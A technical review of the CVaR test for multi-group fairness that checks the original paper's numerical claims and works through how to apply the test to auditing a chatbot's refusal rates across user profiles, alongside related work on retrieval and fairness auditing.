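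The best sampling method depended on the entropy of the weights. At low entropy, weighted sampling with rates proportional to $w_g^{2/3}$ did best. With 512 people and $p$ = 0.05, it kept false alarms below 10% whenever the auditor accepted missing more than 20% of violations. At maximum entropy, attribute-specific sampling was clearly best, and weighted sampling did about as well as the max-gap baseline. Both results agree with the theory, since only weighted sampling needs more samples as entropy grows.

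Calmon and colleagues also report that with 300 people, the area was below 0.2 for the CVaR test under every sampling scheme, while the baseline stayed above 0.3 at every sample size they tried. For equal groups, this result is hard to reconcile with the previous experiment, where weighted sampling had no clear advantage over the baseline even with 512 people.

For equal groups and attribute-specific sampling, Calmon and colleagues report an area of almost 0 with 100 people, which no other method reached even with 1,500. That seems too good if the auditor draws two people per group, as in Theorem 2. With 50 pairs, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 0.035, slightly more than the 0.032 to be detected. Roughly one unfair model in five would get a negative estimate, and the area should be about 0.25. The ranking of the methods is probably more trustworthy than the reported area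 of almost 0.

Still, the test works on samples of a few hundred when the gaps are this large and common, whereas the proofs guarantee a 1% error only for samples in the billions. The simulations don't show how the test would perform on gaps of 0.1 or on real data.

### What 50,000 people are enough for

Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues write that with a dataset of 50,000 people, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9, an auditor can reliably test CVaR fairness for up to $2^{25.2}$ groups. This is enough to cover 25 yes-or-no attributes, compared with 17 for max-gap fairness. As before, they allow an error of 45%.

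They obtained the figure from the lower bound in Theorem 3. A lower bound on the error can show that every test fails beyond some number of groups, but it cannot show that any test succeeds below that number. The figure also doesn't follow from the formula they give for it,

$$2P_{\text{error}} \ge 1 - \frac12\sqrt{\exp\!\left(\frac{1024\,(1-\alpha)\,n^2\epsilon^4}{\alpha^4|G|}\right)-1},$$

which reaches an error of 45% at about $2^{29.9}$ groups.

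The claim is false, and the paper's own construction shows this. The 1,024 in the exponent is much larger than it needs to be. A factor of 64 in it allows for rounding the number of odd groups to a whole number, which has a negligible effect when there are millions of groups, and using the standard form of an inequality in the proof removes another factor of 2. With 8 in place of 1,024, the 45% limit falls to about $2^{22.9}$ groups. At 25 attributes, every test based on 50,000 independent draws has an error of at least 47.6%, because 50,000 people spread over $2^{25}$ groups form only about 37 same-group pairs, and fewer than four of these come from the worst-off tenth of the groups.

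With ten attributes, 50,000 people are too few for any max-gap test, but the CVaR test usually gives the right answer, even in a hard case. In one such case, there are 1,024 groups of equal size and α = 0.9. Nine tenths of the groups have a rate of 0.5, and the rest are split between 0.4 and 0.6. The variance of the rates is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.0005. By a normal approximation, the estimate's typical error is about 0.00023 for a fair model and 0.00027 for this unfair one, so the test is wrong only 2% to 3% of the time. About 60,000 people would reduce that to 1%.

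That is far fewer than the million samples suggested by Corollary 1. The proof bounds the errors in the two parts of the estimate separately, but these errors largely cancel when each group has dozens of people in the sample. At this sample size the auditor has data on every group, so the advantage over a max-gap test comes from the easier task of detecting whether about a hundred groups are off by 0.1, rather than whether a single one is.

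## From classifiers to large models, 2024 to 2026

*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* is about a classifier that stays fixed during the audit and gives each person a yes-or-no result. All its experiments are simulations, and none involves a language model. Using the test on a chatbot therefore extends it beyond the paper, and some parts of the test apply better than others.

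The method's basic setup suits large models. An auditor can record yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a chatbot refused a request, whether its answer was correct or whether a filter flagged the answer, without knowing how the model reached them. Attribute-specific sampling also becomes easier, because an auditor who writes the prompts can invent members of even the rarest group.

### An audit with 1,024 user profiles

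Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot refuses medical questions more often for some kinds of user. The auditor picks ten yes-or-no facts about the user, such as whether they are over 60 or a native speaker, which combine into 1,024 profiles of equal weight. Each prompt gives one profile, followed by a question drawn at random from a large pool. The outcome is 1 if the chatbot refuses.

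With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the threshold for the between-group variance is 0.0005. Two questions per profile, the number in Theorem 2, are too few here. If the chatbot refuses 5% of questions from everyone, the resulting 1,024 pairs give a variance estimate with a typical error of about 0.0015, three times the threshold. But the general definition of attribute-specific sampling lets the auditor take more from each group, and pairs accumulate quickly: 16 questions contain 120 pairs. For a fair model with refusal rate $p$ and $m$ questions for each of $|G|$ profiles, the typical error is about

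$$p(1-p)\sqrt{\frac{2}{|G|\,m(m-1)}}.$$

At $m = 16$ this is 0.00014.

Now suppose the chatbot refuses 17% of questions from 102 of the profiles and 5% from the rest. CVaR fairness is then about 0.11 and the variance about 0.0013. By a normal approximation, an auditor could tell this chatbot from the fair one with an error below 1% by asking 16 questions per profile, or 16,384 in all. The auditor needs fewer questions because the refusal rate is low. If the chatbot refused about half of all questions, the auditor would need 50 to 60 per profile.

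### Repeated and shared questions

The test assumes that the outcomes within a group are independent draws. Running the same prompt twice shows how consistently the chatbot handles that prompt but adds nothing about the profile's other questions, so the repeat does not count as a second draw. Asking every profile the same 16 questions, so that only the profile varies, keeps the draws within a profile independent but makes the profiles depend on one another.

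The table gives the average variance estimate under each design for the two chatbots above, assuming that a chatbot always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The threshold is 0.0005.

| Questions for each profile | Fair chatbot | Unfair chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 16 questions, drawn separately for each profile | 0.000 | 0.0013 |
| One question, run 16 times | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| The same 16 questions for every profile | −0.003 | −0.0017 |

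Repeating one question makes the fair chatbot look very unfair, because each profile gets either 16 refusals or none, and the estimator treats this variation between questions as variation between groups.

Sharing the questions has the opposite effect. If the 16 questions happen to include unusually many sensitive ones, the refusal rate rises for every profile at once, so the overall average is only as reliable as a sample of 16. Squaring it adds about 0.003 on average to the amount that the auditor subtracts, more than enough to hide the unfair chatbot's variance. Instead of squaring the overall average, the auditor can multiply outcomes from different questions, across all profiles, and average the products. For a chatbot that ignores the profile, the variance estimate is then exactly zero. The published proofs do not cover this version.

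Testing for exact equality is also a problem because a chatbot's answers can shift with any change in the prompt, so 1,024 profiles will hardly ever have identical refusal rates. Many small gaps can push the variance over the threshold, as in the earlier example with rates of 0.46 and 0.54, and collecting more data then only makes the alarm more certain. It would be better to decide beforehand how much variance is tolerable and then report the estimated variance with its margin of error.

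### Graded scores

Chatbot answers are often judged by degree, for example with a helpfulness score between 0 and 1. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues state that their results hold only for yes-or-no outcomes, and their formula for a group's squared average, $S_g(S_g-1)/\big(M_g(M_g-1)\big)$, fails for such scores. If two people both score 0.5, the sum $S_g$ is 1 and the formula gives 0, although the squared average is 0.25.

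The formula was a shortcut for multiplying the outcomes of each pair of people and averaging the products. For scores $x_i$, that average is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2 - \sum_i x_i^2}{M_g(M_g-1)}.$$

In the example it gives (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25, as it should.

The upper bounds on error should still hold when scores replace yes-or-no outcomes. The inequality that links the variance to CVaR fairness involves only the groups' averages, so it holds for scores too. The average product is still correct on average, because the two people are drawn independently. A score between 0 and 1 varies no more than a yes-or-no outcome with the same average, because squaring such a score cannot make it larger, and the same is true of the product of two scores. The sampling errors are therefore no larger, and the sample sizes in Theorems 1 and 2 should still hold, at worst with different constants. The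 lower bound also holds because yes-or-no outcomes are a special case of scores.

Using scores can even reduce the amount of data an audit needs. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance estimate is nearly five times less noisy than for refusals at a rate of 5%. But if a second language model assigns the scores and marks down answers to certain profiles, the auditor will attribute that model's bias to the chatbot.

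This change does not extend the test to multicalibration, which Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues give as an example of a criterion their method can't handle. Multicalibration requires a model's predicted probabilities to be accurate within each group at every level of prediction, and a single average per group can't show whether they are.

### Which users, and for what task?

Even a sound fairness test may be of little use for a general-purpose model. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that the established definitions of fairness either do not extend to general-purpose language models or are infeasible in practice. Group fairness compares rates across groups within a population. A tool for predicting reoffending serves one jurisdiction, where an auditor can find out who the defendants are, but a general-purpose chatbot has no such target population.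 They also cite earlier theoretical work showing that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population it might be used on.

The relevant attributes also change with the task. A lender may have to ignore a person's sex, but a doctor needs to know about a pregnancy, and someone drafting an email about a conflict at work may want it to reflect the gender dynamics involved. Removing information to make a model fair at one task can make it worse at another. The work of checking for fairness therefore multiplies with the number of populations, tasks and combinations of attributes.

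CVaR fairness helps with the combinations of attributes, but the auditor still has to choose a task, a population (through the group weights) and attributes that should make no difference to the result. In the medical audit, pregnancy would be a poor choice because it can change which answer is right. Passing that audit shows only that a chatbot meets the test for refusals of medical questions. Anthis and colleagues recommend similar context-specific evaluations in place of general guarantees. They say that they did not develop their argument mathematically and that new frameworks might get around the difficulties.

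The auditor can also test many tasks together. Suppose there are 50 kinds of question and the auditor asks two of each kind for every profile, or 102,400 in all. Refusal rates may differ between tasks for good reasons, so the auditor estimates the between-group variance separately within each task and then averages the 50 estimates. If each task resembles the medical example, the average has a typical error of about 0.0002 for a fair chatbot, and the auditor can tell fair from unfair with an error rate of about 1%. Testing fifty tasks therefore takes about six times as many questions as testing one. However, averaging could hide a chatbot's poor treatment of some profiles in a single task.

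A harder problem is that a profile in a prompt may not represent the people it describes. Real users seldom begin with ten facts about themselves. They reveal who they are through what they ask and how they write, and Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that language models can guess a person's age, gender and location from Reddit posts. They criticise studies that only rewrite a prompt from Standard American English into African American English, since people from different groups differ in more than the features visible in a text. Adding a line that states the user's age is an even cruder way to represent a group.

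Real conversations would be more representative than those with invented users, and Anthis and colleagues want companies to share data on actual use. But an auditor working with real conversations can't create members of a rare group at will and may not know which group a user belongs to, so the CVaR test would lose the easy sampling that makes it attractive for chatbots.

### Representation in image search

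Calmon's group also studied fairness across many groups in image search, where fairness concerns who appears in the results. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, including Monteiro Paes and Calmon, 2024) cites a 2015 study of Google Image Search, which found that women made up 10% of the top 100 results for "CEO", compared with 28% of chief executives in the United States. Modern systems often search with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model such as CLIP computes from images and text. Biases in the embeddings can carry over into the results.

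Balancing the results by gender and by race separately does not balance the combinations, for the same reason that checking one attribute at a time misses fairness gerrymandering. Oesterling and colleagues therefore begin with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of functions, each of which assigns a number to an image. One function might give 1 to images of women over 60 and 0 to all others. If $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of $k$ retrieved images and $Q$ is the reference population, their measure is

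$$\text{MPR} = \sup_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\left|\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{R}} c(x) - \mathbb{E}_Q[c(X)]\right|,$$

the largest difference, over all the functions, between the average in the results and the average in the population.

In practice, a curated dataset stands in for the population, and the number of images it needs depends on how complex $\mathcal{C}$ is. The group's algorithm, MOPR, searches for the selection of images most similar to the query while keeping the selection's MPR under a chosen limit. It repeatedly finds the function whose constraint the current selection violates most and corrects for it. Oesterling and colleagues report that MOPR balances similarity and representation better than competing methods on collections of face and occupation photographs.

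MPR uses the maximum, which CVaR fairness gives up, but this helps little with tiny groups. With 50 image results, 1,024 equally common groups, and one function per group that gives 1 to its members and 0 to everyone else, at least 974 groups must be absent, but each is underrepresented by only about 0.001. Any group that appears is overrepresented by at least 0.019, so MPR is at least that high whichever groups are left out. As in the subgroup criterion of Kearns and colleagues, a group's size limits how much its absence can count. MPR is more useful for broad combinations, such as pairs of attributes, which 50 images can represent.

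It also leaves open which population the results should match. If $Q$ is biased, the results will be too, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. Anthis and colleagues similarly say it is unsettled whether results for the same search, "CEO", should show the genders equally or in the proportions found among chief executives where the user lives.

### Naming the group, probing the model and following its updates

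When the CVaR test detects unfairness, it doesn't identify which group is badly treated. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) test each group separately, comparing its rate of positive decisions with everyone else's. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 positive and 30 negative decisions, the researchers use a standard large-sample test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates, updates it with the data and gives a range of plausible differences between them. The auditor reports a violation if the range excludes zero.

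Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how large a group must be for the method to reach a verdict. If a model turns down 30% of people overall, at least six people in a group of ten must be turned down before the method classifies the group as disadvantaged. If the overall rate is 50%, the number rises to nine. If it is 90%, the group must have at least 35 members, even if all of them are turned down. On census records and data on criminal defendants, a fixed threshold of 0.1 flagged some small groups whose results were too uncertain to support any conclusion.

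Their guarantee covers one group at a time. At the 5% level, testing 1,024 fairly treated groups would produce roughly 50 false alarms, so an auditor with many groups needs a stricter level. In the chatbot example, an auditor might flag every profile with at least four refusals out of 16. That rule would catch about 29 of the 102 badly treated profiles and wrongly flag six or seven others. So the same data can support a reliable verdict on the chatbot as a whole but only a partial list of the profiles it treats badly. Ferrara and colleagues also use exact equality as their null hypothesis, so in a very large group even a trivial difference can be flagged as a violation.

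*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) estimates the largest difference between any two groups and shows where it arises. The auditor submits one person from each group and learns only the differences between the model's decisions. The auditor then uses these answers to learn a function, called the bias probe, that describes how the differences vary with features such as income or age. The model is harder to copy because its owner does not reveal individual decisions. A version of the method also tolerates an owner who falsifies some answers to hide unfairness, whereas the CVaR test relies on every outcome being reported truthfully. In one experiment with a 40% chance of tampering, the average error of the estimate rose only from 0.019 to 0.021.

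The experiments on real data had two or four groups. With 1,024 groups, a single query would need 1,024 people, one from each group, and would return more than half a million pairwise differences. Even a small number of queries would then require many people, and the advantage of the CVaR test is that it needs few.

Developers also update their models, and an audit of one version may not apply to the next. In January 2026, Ajarra and Basu's *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* examined how an auditor could estimate the gap between two groups and also identify which replacement models would leave it unchanged. They tested this by replacing a logistic regression with a small neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 samples, the error in the estimated gap was about 0.023 on the data about criminal defendants and 0.008 on data about school students. They suggest language models as a future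 application, but their method requires knowing the class of possible replacements. The sample size grows with the complexity of that class, which would probably be enormous for a language model. It may well be easier to repeat the 16,384-question audit after each update.

None of these three papers cites the CVaR paper or compares its method with the CVaR test. An auditor choosing among the methods has to compare their guarantees, because there are no results from running them on the same model.
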